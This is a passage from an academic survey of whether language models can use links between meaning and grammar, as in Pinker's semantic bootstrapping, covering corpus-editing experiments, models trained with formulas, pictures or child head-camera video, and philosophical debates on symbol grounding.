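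A cue removed from one kind of sentence may survive in others. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, studied dative sentences, which allow two orders ("gave her the book" or "gave the book to her"). English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first, and so did models trained on 88 million words of ordinary text. The correlation between relative length and the models' choice was −0.43, where a negative value means "shorter first". The preference weakened when every dative sentence appeared in both orders (−0.33) and when the text had no dative sentences (−0.24). It disappeared only when every dative sentence put the longer phrase first (0.03). The models were evidently learning "shorter first" from other kinds of sentence as well.

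### Removing the match between agents and subjects

The missing experiment would make the kind of thing a noun names useless for predicting whether it is a subject. Deng, Xu and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking*, counted how strong this link is in film and television subtitles. They found 1,030,757 clauses with one subject and one object:

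| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Animate | 962,116 | 109,354 |
| Inanimate | 68,641 | 921,403 |

From these counts,

P(subject | animate) = 962,116 / 1,071,470 ≈ 90%

P(subject | inanimate) = 68,641 / 990,044 ≈ 7%

The edit has to make the two figures equal. Animacy is only a stand-in for agency, but it is much easier to label.

One way is to shuffle the subject and object phrases across the whole corpus. In this "flattened" text, any phrase can land in any position, so both probabilities become 50%, while every phrase appears exactly as often as before. Shuffling also destroys pairings such as "dog" with "barks", which may help the learner for the reasons that Hobbs and McCoy give. The experiment therefore needs a third, "matched" text, in which animate phrases change places only with animate phrases and inanimate ones with inanimate ones. This breaks up the individual pairings but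 leaves the 90% and 7% unchanged.

| Version | Two example sentences |
|---|---|
| Original | The girl dropped the cup. The dog wants a biscuit. |
| Matched | The dog dropped a biscuit. The girl wants the cup. |
| Flattened | A biscuit dropped the girl. The cup wants the dog. |

The researcher would have to hold several other things constant:

- Verbs must agree with their new subjects, and pronouns must change form, so that "I want it" becomes "it wants me". Otherwise the text would resemble a language with free word order, in which "the cup wants the dog" can mean that the dog wants the cup.
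- Pronouns must go into the deck along with the nouns. In Deng and colleagues' clauses, 88% of the subjects were pronouns, so leaving them in place would preserve most of the link.
- The deck must also include the subjects of verbs without objects, as in "the dog barked", because Yao and colleagues' models picked up a cue from sentences outside the edited type. The share of subjects will then no longer be 50%, but it should still be the same for animate and inanimate phrases.
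- Word order, grammatical words, sentence length, the amount of text and the model's design must stay the same in all three versions.

Automatic tools for finding subjects will miss some. Yao and colleagues read 4,000 sentences that their tool had passed over and found one that it should have caught. They estimated that about 2,250 such sentences remained in the corpus, and added the same number with the opposite pattern to offset them. Researchers must also decide in advance whether to count teddy bears and talking trains as animate.

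Retraining takes little compute. Deng and colleagues needed about six hours on one graphics processor to train each of their models on 184 million tokens, so training three versions with ten seeds each would take about 180 hours.

The tests should measure grammar, using sentences in which animacy doesn't help identify the subject. For example, they could test agreement with "the girl near the boys runs", where both nouns are animate, or "the cup near the plates falls", where neither is. With a sentence like "the girl near the cups runs", models trained on the flattened text could fail only because they had never learned that girls are more likely than cups to run. Tests with invented nouns would also check whether the models had learned a rule rather than a list of words.

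The important comparison is between the matched and flattened texts. If models trained on the flattened text learn agreement more slowly or less well, then the models trained on the matched text were using the kind of noun to find the subject. That would be evidence that a text-only model can use a correspondence between meaning and grammar to learn grammar, though what it learned about animacy would also have come from text. A difference that appears early and later vanishes would count too, because Pinker's hypothesis is about how learners get started. The researcher should therefore save copies of each model from the first few per cent of training onwards.

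If the two groups do equally well, the models used other cues to find subjects, such as word order and endings, as Ambridge and colleagues would expect. If they do equally well but worse than models trained on the original text, the help probably came from the individual pairings. The flattened text might even produce better grammar, since a model that can't guess the subject from the kind of noun has to learn the agreement rule.

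Models trained on the flattened text might also do poorly only because strange text is harder to learn from. Yao and colleagues faced this problem when they reordered whole corpora, and they checked how well each model predicted new text of the kind it was trained on. Some models that predicted better than others still had a weaker preference for "shorter first", so general ability didn't explain the preference. The researcher could test a rule that has nothing to do with subjects, such as the agreement in "this cup" and "these cups". If the models trained on flattened text are as far behind on that rule as they are on subjects, the edit has made them worse in general.

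### Why nouns and verbs resist the same edit

The correspondence assumption also covers words for things and words for actions, but the method fails for these. Suppose a researcher swaps "dog" and "chase" throughout the corpus, in all their forms, so that "the dog chased the cat" becomes "the chase dogged the cat". To an English speaker, a word for an animal has become a verb. But a model that receives each word as an arbitrary token would learn exactly what it would have learned from the original, with two labels swapped. The edit removes no cue, because the model had no prior link between "dog" and animals.

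An experimenter can edit the link between agents and subjects because it shows up in the text, where the nouns that come before "want" and "think" also tend to come before "chase". The link between naming a thing and being a noun depends on what the word names, so an experimenter can break it only for a learner that has some access to the things themselves. Using "dog" as a noun in half its sentences and a verb in the other half would change the text's statistics, but it would also leave the model without a clear category of noun to learn.

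## Supplying meaning in training and comparing with text alone

A text-only model has no access to the things words refer to, so an experiment on how those things help with learning grammar needs a model that also receives a meaning signal. The cleanest design compares that model with one of the same kind trained on the same sentences as text alone.

Researchers have supplied meaning in training as logical formulas, written notes about the scene, pictures, and video from head-mounted cameras worn by young children. Roughly, the more closely these signals resemble what a child perceives, the less they have helped models with grammar so far.

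### Formulas for what one child heard

Abend, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2017) implemented semantic bootstrapping as a program in *Bootstrapping Language Acquisition*. The program learned from sentences that adults said to a girl called Eve when she was 18 to 27 months old, taken from transcripts now in CHILDES. Each sentence came with a logical formula for its meaning.

Suppose the learner first receives "more doggies" with the meaning more(dogs). It considers every way of matching parts of the phrase to parts of the meaning. "More" might mean more and "doggies" might mean dogs, or the reverse, or the phrase might be a single unit. Nothing yet favours either pairing of the words. Then "more cookies" arrives with the meaning more(cookies). The word "more" and the meaning more have now appeared together twice, so that pairing gains probability. So does the grammar rule that a word like "more"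 comes before its noun. When an unfamiliar word later follows "more", the rule helps the learner work out what it means.

The learner went through 4,915 sentences once each, in the order Eve heard them. The researchers estimated that these were less than 2% of what she heard in that period. To imitate a child who isn't sure what a parent is talking about, they also supplied wrong meanings taken from neighbouring sentences. Even with six wrong meanings for every right one, the learner came to favour the English order of subject, verb, object. With two wrong meanings, its preference stayed weak until the researchers changed how quickly its learning slowed down. They attributed this sensitivity to the small amount of data.

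The trained learner could also use grammar to infer what a new word means. Given "Mary blicks John", it could work out that blicking is something Mary does to John. It therefore showed Gleitman's syntactic bootstrapping without a separate mechanism for it.

But the program had a lot of help. It started with a general theory of how phrases combine, and it considered only six word orders for verbs with objects, because the researchers had ruled out two that occur only in ergative languages. They generated the formulas largely by computer from grammatical annotations of the transcripts, so each meaning mirrors the grammar of its sentence more closely than a scene would. The form of a noun's meaning already determined its category, and the researchers saw no point in testing whether the program could learn it.

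The procedure has no text-only version to compare with, because it learns by dividing up meanings and can't learn from a sentence supplied without one. *A Language-agnostic Model of Child Language Acquisition* (2024) describes a learner that divides sentences and meanings in the same way, and applies it to transcripts of an English-speaking child, Adam, and a Hebrew-speaking child, Hagar. Learners like these show that Pinker's procedure can work for a child who already has well-structured meanings, but they don't show that a child needs them.

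### Formulas for a network without built-in grammar

Yedetore and Kim (2024), in *Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers*, did train twins, and their networks had no grammar built in. They tested how the networks form English yes/no questions. "The newt does sleep" becomes "Does the newt sleep?", and a learner could explain this by either of two rules. One moves the first auxiliary verb (a word like "does" or "doesn't") to the front. The other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For most sentences the rules give the same question, but they disagree about "The newt who does sleep doesn't swim":

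- moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Doesn't the newt who does sleep swim?"
- moving the first auxiliary gives "Does the newt who sleep doesn't swim?"

Linguists call the main-clause rule hierarchical, because it depends on the structure of the sentence and not just on the order of the words.

The form-only networks trained on 100,000 examples from an artificial grammar. Half the examples asked the network to copy a statement, and half asked it to turn one into a question. Every question fitted both rules. The other networks trained on the same examples and also learned to translate the statements into logic. For "the newt does sleep" the translation was

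Sleep(ιx.Newt(x)),

which reads roughly as "the x that is a newt sleeps".

All the networks formed new questions of the familiar kind perfectly. On sentences where the rules disagree, the form-only networks began the question with the main clause's auxiliary an average of 5% of the time over ten runs, compared with 60% for the networks that had also learned the translations. Yedetore and Kim scored only the first word because the networks seldom got the whole question right.

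The 5% figure understates what a learner can get from text. Training in that experiment counted only errors in the output, as in machine translation, whereas a language model has to predict every word, including those of the original statement. When Yedetore and Kim trained networks as language models for 300,000 steps, the form-only ones mastered familiar questions within 10,000 steps and initially followed the first-auxiliary rule. Much later, many shifted towards the hierarchical rule, a kind of delayed change called grokking. Some eventually followed it perfectly, while others had only a slight preference for it. The networks that also learned meanings reached the rule much earlier, and their results varied far less from run to run.

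Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, compared five kinds of training, none of which supplied meanings. Only language modelling led consistently to hierarchical rules. On English questions, networks trained that way followed the hierarchical rule about 76% of the time on average, and some runs reached 100%. Translation-style training failed on the same task at every network size. The researchers suggest that language models learn hierarchical rules because a hierarchical grammar is often the simplest one that fits the data. They also found that one part of a network could implement the hierarchical rule while another implemented a rule based on word order, and that both parts persisted throughout training.

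For a text-only model, then, meaning made the right rule come sooner and more dependably, but some models found the rule without it.

### Why the formulas helped

Yedetore and Kim ran several controls to find out what the networks gained from the formulas. Copying formulas, without translating sentences into them, gave no benefit, so the help came from the relation between sentence and meaning, not from practice with structured expressions. The benefit also didn't depend on the original formulas having the sign for "doesn't" at the front, where the auxiliary goes in a question. The networks still benefited when the researchers replaced that sign with a tense marker at the end.

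Another control replaced the meanings with a grammatical exercise in which language models put brackets around the main auxiliary, as in "the newt ( does ) sleep". These models also learned the hierarchical rule quickly and with little variation. Bracketing the main verb gave no advantage over text alone, and marking every phrase gave unreliable results. The formulas may therefore have helped mainly by making the network pick out the main auxiliary, which a purely grammatical cue can also do.

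Ordinary text contains such a cue. "Do" goes with "newts" and "does" with "newt", so a model that predicts the main auxiliary of a sentence has to identify the sentence's subject. Yedetore and Kim removed all the plurals to eliminate this cue. Eight of the ten form-only language models then learned the first-auxiliary rule, and the other two followed the hierarchical rule 43% and 67% of the time. The models that also learned meanings still generalized hierarchically.

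This is the strongest case for meaning supplying something that the text lacks, though the researchers had removed the cue from the text themselves. Real English speech contains plurals and many other clues to structure. Yedetore and Kim describe their formulas as an upper bound on what a child could know about a sentence's meaning. They thought noisier meanings would be unlikely to help if these perfect ones didn't.

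### Separate tokens for the scene and for speech

People who transcribed conversations for CHILDES often noted what was going on, with remarks such as "runs to toy box" or "dog is barking". Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, used these notes as a stand-in for the scene. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for notes and one for speech. The model therefore has to learn any connection between the "book" in the note "takes book from mother" and the "book" in the spoken "a book in it", just as it would for "book" and "spoon".

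In a typical test item, a note mentions that the child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this", with the next word missing. The researchers measured how surprising the spoken "book" was to the model in that position. For a word w after a context c, this surprisal is the same quantity that the training loss averages:

s(w | c) = −log P(w | c).

They then replaced the book in the note with something else, such as a toy, and measured again. The grounding information gain for "book" is the average difference:

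G(book) = average of [s(book | note mentions another thing) − s(book | note mentions a book)].

Suppose the model gives the spoken "book" a probability of 0.08 after a note about a book, 0.01 after a note about a toy, and 0.02 after a note about a cup (the numbers are invented). With natural logarithms, the surprisals are about 2.53, 4.61 and 3.91. The second and third exceed the first by 2.08 and 1.38, so G, the average of these differences, is about 1.73. A value of zero would mean the note made no difference. Wu and colleagues calculated G for 100 common nouns, with ten contexts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as replacements.

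They trained every network from scratch to predict the next token, with five random seeds. In transformers, the surprisal of the right word kept falling when the note matched but soon stopped falling when it didn't. Mamba-2, one of a newer family called state-space models, gave the same result. In an LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a running summary, the two surprisals hardly diverged. The researchers attribute this to the compression and to the LSTM's inability to look up a particular earlier word.

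The networks might have learned only that the two tokens for "book" often occur close together. To check, the researchers counted how often each pair occurred in the same stretch of 512 tokens and tested how well the counts predicted the gain. In transformers and Mamba-2, the counts predicted it well early in training but less and less well later, even as the gain kept growing, so closeness doesn't explain all of it. Subtler patterns in the text might still explain the rest. For example, both tokens for "book" might tend to occur near tokens for reading.

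Wu and colleagues also found where the network makes the connection. In a 12-layer transformer, a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, carried information from the word in the note to the point where the model predicts the spoken word. Switching off these "aggregate heads" late in training raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76. Unlike a successful probe, this result shows that the model uses the connection when it predicts words.

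Linking one set of tokens to another may not count as grounding, since the notes are themselves words that a transcriber wrote. For the network, the experiment resembles Harnad's Chinese dictionary with a second unknown language added. A learner could match the two languages perfectly without knowing what either is about. Wu and colleagues accept that this version of their experiment can be seen as a study of symbol binding, or how symbols become connected with one another.

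They repeated the experiment with photographs and dialogues about them. The scene tokens now came from DINOv2, a network trained only on images. To create mismatches, they used an image generator to repaint the part of the photograph that showed the object. The gap in surprisal was smaller than with written notes but still clear, and switching off the aggregate heads again made the right word more surprising. This version comes closer to Harnad's proposal because it links words to images rather than to other words. Whether it comes close enough depends on what counts as grounding, which philosophers dispute.

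The experiment covers only part of semantic bootstrapping's perception assumption. It shows that a network trained only on prediction can connect nouns with things in the scene. But Wu and colleagues compared matched and mismatched scenes within the same network, not with an otherwise identical network trained without scenes. They also didn't test whether the connection helped the network learn grammar.

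### Pictures as a clue to grammar

*Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (Kuribayashi and Baldwin, 2023) made that comparison for subject-verb agreement. In "a girl with a hat walks", both nouns are singular, so the verb could agree with either. Hobbs and McCoy's models resolved this ambiguity from predictable word pairings, but a picture could resolve it more directly by showing the girl walking. Kuribayashi and Baldwin trained two groups of models to produce captions, one with matching pictures and the other with images of random noise. They then tested both groups on captions where the subject and the noun nearest the verb differ in number.

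One experiment used about 349,000 captioned photographs from the web. Across 20 versions of the setup, the pictures made no substantial difference to how soon the models learned the right rule. Another experiment used 15,000 simple generated drawings with captions such as "two red rectangles with a black circle play soccer". There, the models with pictures learned the rule faster, most noticeably early in training.

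The drawings showed only what the captions mentioned, and every word matched a single visual feature. Kuribayashi and Baldwin treated them as a rough stand-in for situations where something, such as an adult pointing or looking, directs the learner's attention to the right part of the scene. So the meaning signal helped when someone had already picked out most of what mattered in the scene, but not when the model had to do so itself.

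In *Reframing linguistic bootstrapping as joint inference using visually-grounded grammar induction models*, Eva Portelance, Siva Reddy and Timothy O'Donnell studied more of the grammar. Their learner is a grammar induction model, not a language model, and it searches for a set of grammatical rules that makes its training sentences probable. It starts with up to 60 word categories and 30 phrase categories, and isn't told what any of them stand for. It trained on about 10,000 clip-art scenes in the style of a children's book, each with six sentences such as "Jenny puts the pizza beside the pie". Training also rewarded the learner when the phrases it found matched the picture.

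The researchers varied when each goal applied. They scored the learner's phrases against an automatic parser's and its word categories against standard parts of speech. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Learner | Phrases | Word categories |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and grammar together | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Pictures first, grammar added halfway | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Grammar first, pictures added halfway | 0.42 | 0.82 |
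| Together, with exact data about each scene instead of pictures | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Fixed right-branching rule, no learning | 0.85 | not scored |

The phrase test is easy in English, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.42 may overstate the benefit of seeing the pictures early. The last row gives the score for the right-branching rule, which splits off the first word, then the next, and so on, to produce "[the [dog [chased [the cat]]]]". A program that applies this rule to every sentence, without learning anything, scores 0.85. The best learner beats it by a small margin.

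The learner that scored 0.42 wasn't trained on text alone either, because it had pictures for the second half of its training. According to Portelance and colleagues, it had by then settled on phrases that were too far from the right ones for the pictures to correct. They report that similar learners without pictures scored between 0.36 and 0.55 on other collections of sentences. A text-only version of this learner would probably have done poorly too, but those scores come from different material.

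The results on training order also fit poorly with Pinker's account, in which the child understands something of the scene before knowing any grammar. The learner that started with pictures did worse on phrases than the one trained on both goals throughout, and its results varied more between runs. Portelance and colleagues conclude that meaning and grammar constrain each other during learning, and that neither has to come first.

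The word categories matter more for Pinker's hypothesis, and the four learners scored almost the same on them. The one sign that early pictures may have helped is that the learner that began with grammar alone formed no category that clearly corresponded to verbs. Its overall score does not show this.

The researchers also tested whether the learners could tell who was acting, using 50 pictures with pairs of sentences such as "Jenny is waving to Mike" and "Mike is waving to Jenny". The learner that had both goals from the start rose above chance and then levelled off. The learner with exact data about each scene did best, which suggests that the difficulty was in identifying the agent from the picture, something Pinker assumed children could do.

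### Breaking the link between things and nouns

Pictures let a researcher keep the text the same and change what it describes, which isn't possible with text alone. In one version of the pictures, nouns go with objects and verbs with actions, as in English. In the other, half the nouns go with actions and half the verbs with objects, so meaning no longer predicts the category. Exchanging the words "dog" and "chase" throughout a corpus wouldn't achieve this. It changes nothing for a text-only model, and with pictures, a consistent exchange would only make the word "chase" go with pictures of dogs.

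A text-only twin would learn the same thing in both cases, since its text is identical. If models with the English-like pictures learned nouns and verbs sooner than models with the scrambled ones, they would be using the match between things and nouns. Drawings like those of Kuribayashi and Baldwin would be easiest to rearrange, although some sentences would describe very odd scenes. Apparently nobody has tried this experiment.

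### Recordings from a child's point of view

Drawings and captions are much tidier than what a child sees. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera that one child wore. The network learned to match words to pictures. In tests on 22 common categories, it chose the right picture out of four 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

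Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the work in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, using about 500 hours of recordings from three children aged 6 to 32 months and training separate networks for each child. On 41 categories, such as "ball", "knee" and "kitchen", the best networks for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score was for networks trained on recordings of a child whose parents often talked about things unrelated to what the camera showed. More elaborate ways of processing the sentence didn't consistently help.

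These networks receive something like a child's perception, and they learn what some words refer to. But the test uses names for visible things, the words that the undergraduates in the muted-video experiments also found easiest. It doesn't test verbs or grammar. It also can't be given to a text-only model for comparison, because it requires choosing between pictures.

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, tested both words and grammar on a larger collection, 863 hours of video from 31 children. They first measured how well the speech matched the video. A network trained on captioned web images rated how well each utterance fitted what the camera showed at that moment, and then rated shuffled pairs. On a scale where 0 means that real pairs match no better than shuffled ones and 1 means that the two sets of ratings don't overlap, captioned photographs scored 0.916, instructional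 videos 0.193, and the children's recordings 0.012. A network trained on captions may miss connections that a child understands, but the children's low score fits Gleitman's complaint that parents rarely narrate what is happening.

Lin and colleagues then trained two kinds of model on each collection and tested them on matching pictures with words and sentences, where guessing would score 50%. Models trained on the children's recordings scored 53.6% and 50.5%, and those trained on captioned photographs 66.5% and 61.9%. Vong and Lake's networks probably beat chance because their test pictures came from the same child's surroundings as their training data, whereas Lin and colleagues also tested rarer words and unfamiliar styles of picture.

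They also gave some of the photographs the wrong captions to see how much mismatch a model can tolerate. The model that learns by matching pictures to sentences scored 65.9% with a quarter of the captions wrong, 64.6% with half wrong, and 61.2% with three quarters wrong, and fell to chance only when all were wrong. The model that learns by writing captions tolerated much less mismatch and was near chance with three quarters wrong. So a learner can cope with many irrelevant utterances, as Pinker's hypothesis requires, provided that a fair share of the others describe the scene clearly.

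Lin and colleagues tested the language part of each model on grammar before and after training with images. Chance performance is again 50%. One language part was a version of BERT and the other a version of GPT-2. This comparison is the most useful for semantic bootstrapping because the "before" version is the same language model trained only on text.

| Training material | BERT, text only | BERT, with images | GPT-2, text only | GPT-2, with images |
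|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's recordings | 72.9 | 71.8 | 61.7 | 55.9 |
| Adults' head-camera recordings | 76.8 | 73.5 | 57.4 | 52.9 |
| Instructional videos | 76.4 | 71.8 | 56.5 | 53.0 |
| Captioned photographs | 71.1 | 71.5 | 58.4 | 55.8 |

Adding images never produced a real gain in grammar and usually made it worse. Even captioned photographs, where picture and sentence match closely, raised BERT's score by only 0.4 points, about as much as scores vary between runs. BERT still scored 70.5 when every caption was wrong, so it had evidently learned its grammar from the text.

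This comparison has a weakness as a test of Pinker's hypothesis, because the models received images only after they had learned from text, whereas a child who uses scenes to start learning grammar has them from the beginning. The losses may also reflect forgetting, since training a model on a new task often makes it worse at the old one. GPT-2 lost more than BERT, and only BERT kept training on its original task of filling in words while it learned to match images.

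### What the signal adds

The studies suggest that supplying meaning in training makes learning faster and more consistent, as long as the signal conveys the meaning clearly. This is roughly what Pinker's hypothesis predicts, since it concerns how a learner gets started, and a child has far less time and text than a large language model. The gain may be negligible for a large model because, as Yedetore and Kim point out, models trained on huge amounts of text might learn the same rules anyway.

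There is less evidence that meaning gives a learner some part of grammar that text cannot. The closest case is the artificial language without plurals, but there a grammatical cue had served the same purpose until the researchers removed it. Text certainly can't supply the connection between a word and the thing it names. Kuribayashi and Baldwin note that an advantage for models with pictures on a test of matching words to pictures is unsurprising and doesn't show that they have better grammar.

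A better signal could still help. *Collocational bootstrapping* notes that networks trained on child-directed text sometimes make the verb agree with the wrong noun, as children do. Lin and colleagues suggest that models need to follow gaze and pointing, connect speech with things that happened a moment ago or are about to happen, and learn from actions and their effects. Such cues may be what the children who heard English only from television lacked.

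So far, the results on the most realistic material don't fit the order that Pinker proposed. From transcripts of the children's recordings alone, BERT learned enough to choose the grammatical sentence nearly three times out of four. From the same recordings, the models learned almost nothing about which words go with which pictures. Children learn from situations like these, so either they get much more out of a scene than current models do, or they rely on the patterns in speech more than semantic bootstrapping assumes.

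## Deciding what would count as grounded meaning

Researchers disagree about what it takes for a language model's words to be grounded. Some accounts imply that a text-only model's words can't be grounded, whatever experiments show, while others imply that they are grounded even if the model has learned no grammar. A result about semantic bootstrapping has no bearing on grounding until someone chooses between these accounts.

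### Contact through the senses

Harnad still holds, as he did in 1990, that some of a system's symbols must connect to an ability to recognise the things they name. In *Language writ large* (2025), he applies this requirement to language models through a dialogue with GPT-4. He concludes that ChatGPT doesn't understand what it writes, though its performance surprised him and he offers only hunches to explain it. He distinguishes direct grounding, which comes from sensing things and acting on them, from indirect grounding, which comes from verbal description. He argues that the indirect kind is parasitic on the direct kind, and a language model has only descriptions.

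His test for grounding, T3, extends the original Turing test, which he calls T2. A machine passes T2 if its written conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. To pass T3, it must also match what people can do with the things they talk about, such as finding the cat and picking it up.

The argument for insisting on T3 builds on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined answering Chinese messages by following a program's rules by hand. He could do it perfectly without understanding a word, so running the program can't be enough for understanding. Harnad points out that Searle can take the program's place only because anyone can carry out a computation. Searle couldn't take the place of a T3 robot this way, since seeing a cat takes more than following rules.

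A robot body may not help, however. Gubelmann (2024) writes in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* that philosophers generally agree it doesn't solve Searle's puzzle, because the robot's sensor signals could reach the man in the room as more symbols he doesn't understand. People can also learn words without some of the senses, as blind children do with "look" and "pink". Harnad can accept this second point, because he asks only for a base of directly grounded words. A blind child can get that base through touch, hearing and a body, and a text-only model has none of these.

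The perception assumption is close to Harnad's requirement, since a child who learns "dog" by watching dogs grounds the word directly. The correspondence assumption has little to do with grounding, because a model that predicts agents will be subjects has connected one pattern of symbols with another. Harnad also restricts the grounding problem to content words like "cat", which have referents, and excludes words like "if", which have only grammatical uses that rules can describe. On that view, a model could in principle learn everything about grammatical words from text without making any progress on the grounding problem.

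### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller set a different requirement in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. They argue that understanding language means working out from the words what the speaker is trying to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. To illustrate this, they imagine two people stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them.

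The octopus gets through small talk, but the remaining islander then asks for help building a coconut catapult or fighting off a bear with a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail here because it had never connected the word "stick" with any sticks. Their underlying argument doesn't depend on such requests. They argue that meaning relates words to something else, and the octopus has received only the words.

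The bear example is a poor test of this, as Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson pointed out in 2021. Most people couldn't give useful advice about bears either, and nobody concludes that they don't understand English. Gubelmann adds a second pair of islanders who are expert bear fighters and talk about nothing else. An octopus that listened to them long enough could give excellent advice without ever having encountered a stick. Current chatbots are in a similar position, since they have been trained on text from a great many experts.

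Another reply separates what a word refers to from how it relates to other words. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that meaning lies largely in the relations. Someone who knows that a stick is usually wooden, is longer than it is wide, can break, and can be waved at an animal knows much of what "stick" means, and text conveys all of that. If they are right, the octopus lacks the reference of "stick" but has a good part of its meaning. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, answer that human concepts are related to one another because of people's sensory experience and social practices, so a similar network inside a model needn't be the same kind of thing. That may be true, but it assumes that grounding adds something the relations don't contain, which Piantadosi and Hill dispute.

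Gubelmann rejects the requirement altogether. He traces the grounding problem to the theory that the mind works by manipulating inner symbols, which then need to be connected to the world. He prefers the view that a word's meaning lies in the social norms for using it correctly, which leaves no gap between symbol and thing. Floridi and colleagues reply that taking part in such a practice involves giving reasons and answering for what one says. When human feedback changes a model's parameters, the model hasn't accepted a reason, and the people who built or used it remain responsible for its output.

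Semantic bootstrapping is relevant to Bender and Koller's requirement mainly because of its perception assumption. Pinker's child works out from the scene what the parent is talking about, which is almost exactly what their octopus can't do. The correspondence assumption concerns how words behave in sentences, so for Piantadosi and Hill a learned link between agents and subjects would be a small part of meaning. For Gubelmann, neither assumption matters as long as the model uses words correctly.

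### Borrowed reference

A person who has never been to France can still refer to Paris because they learned the name from other people, some of whom had been there. According to Gubelmann's summary, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's words can refer in a similar way, because the text it learned from has a history that leads back to the things the writers were writing about. An advantage of this argument is that it applies a rule we already need to explain how people refer, since nearly everyone uses names for people and places they have never seen.

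Floridi and colleagues accept the history and reject the conclusion. In their view, language models don't solve the grounding problem but get round it, by working on text that people have already grounded. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems as objects connected by arrows. One route in their diagram starts from a person's situation h, meaning a question together with what the person already knows. It leads through reliable texts to P_human(h), the set of claims a well-informed person could draw from them. The other route leads through a prompt and a model's output to P_AI(h), the set of claims a reader takes from that output. The model's answer is sound when

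P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, when it contains no claim missing from the human set. An Air Canada chatbot failed this condition when it told a customer about a refund policy that the airline's documents didn't contain.

Another arrow in the diagram, x: H → W, runs from people to the world and stands for experience. The model's route has no such arrow. A model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", which Floridi and colleagues say falls short of learning that Paris is the capital. It finds patterns in people's descriptions but has no access to the patterns they describe. They say it has inherited the results of grounding but does not possess grounding itself.

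The mathematics doesn't establish this. The soundness condition compares a model's claims with claims people could draw from texts, so a model could satisfy it for every question and Floridi and colleagues would still call it ungrounded. Their conclusion depends on the arrow missing from their diagram, and its absence is a premise. They also deny the arrow to models that process photographs, because an image file is a representation that people made, and to today's robots, because a robot processes sensor data. But human eyes also turn light into signals. So their account has to distinguish processing signals from having experiences, and they concede that philosophers dispute whether a sufficiently rich connection between sensing and acting could ever be enough. Harnad's requirement is easier to apply here, because he separates whether a machine feels anything from what it can do.

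Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière take a position in between. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and consider reference to particular things in the world the most important. They suggest that training on human feedback might give some of a model's internal states the function of tracking the world, and that training on prediction alone might do so in limited domains. Floridi and colleagues reply that any such tracking still comes to the model through human text.

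If words inherit their reference, neither of Pinker's assumptions matters to whether a model's words refer. A small model that has barely begun to learn grammar uses words with the same history as a large model's. For Floridi and colleagues, perception matters a great deal, but an experimenter can't supply it by adding pictures or logical formulas to the training text. Even if pictures had greatly improved the models' grammar, Floridi and colleagues would have counted this as richer borrowing. On their view, a learned link between agents and subjects would be one more pattern that human grounding had left in the text.

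### Correlation with the world

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has treated grounding as a correlation between a system's symbols and features of the world. The philosopher Fred Dretske had analysed knowledge in a similar spirit in 1981, as a flow of information from the world to the mind. A simple version says that a symbol X carries information about a feature F when

P(F | X) > P(F).

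Suppose that it rains on 20% of days, and that a model reads a diary with an entry for each day. If it rained on 80% of the days for which a certain unit in the model is active, the unit carries information about rain. The model doesn't need any direct contact with rain for this to be true. Researchers can measure such a correlation without deciding whether the model experiences anything, and a thermometer or a nerve cell can carry information in the same way.

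The condition is easy to meet, perhaps too easy. The unit would also correlate with wet roads and umbrella sales, and the formula doesn't determine whether the unit is about those or about rain. Gleitman's example of the hounds and the fox raises the same difficulty, because whatever correlates with chasing also correlates with fleeing. Floridi and colleagues would also object that the model's information about rain came through the person who kept the diary. But someone who reads about a storm in a newspaper also relies on a writer, so the objection can't simply be that the information is second-hand.

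Both of Pinker's assumptions are relevant here because both involve correlations. Information about a scene can reach a learner through perception or through text. Under the correspondence assumption, grammar itself carries some of this information. In the film and television subtitles that Deng and colleagues counted, 93% of subjects were animate, compared with 52% of subjects and objects together. A model that had learned only to pick out subjects would therefore have an internal state that carried information about which participant was animate, at least in the worlds that films describe.

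### Matching one structure to another

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, propose that the overall pattern of a model's words can ground them. Words and pictures enter a model as vectors, and similar items get similar vectors. What matters is how each item relates to all the others. Suppose that a text-trained model and a vision model give these similarities, where nobody has told us what the picture groups X, Y and Z show (the numbers are invented):

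| Words | Similarity | Picture groups | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 0.80 | X and Z | 0.70 |
| dog and truck | 0.20 | X and Y | 0.25 |
| cat and truck | 0.10 | Y and Z | 0.15 |

The most similar words are "dog" and "cat", so X and Z should be the animals, which makes Y the truck. The truck is more similar to the dog than to the cat, so X is the dog and Z is the cat. Of the six ways to assign the words, only this one puts the similarities in the same order.

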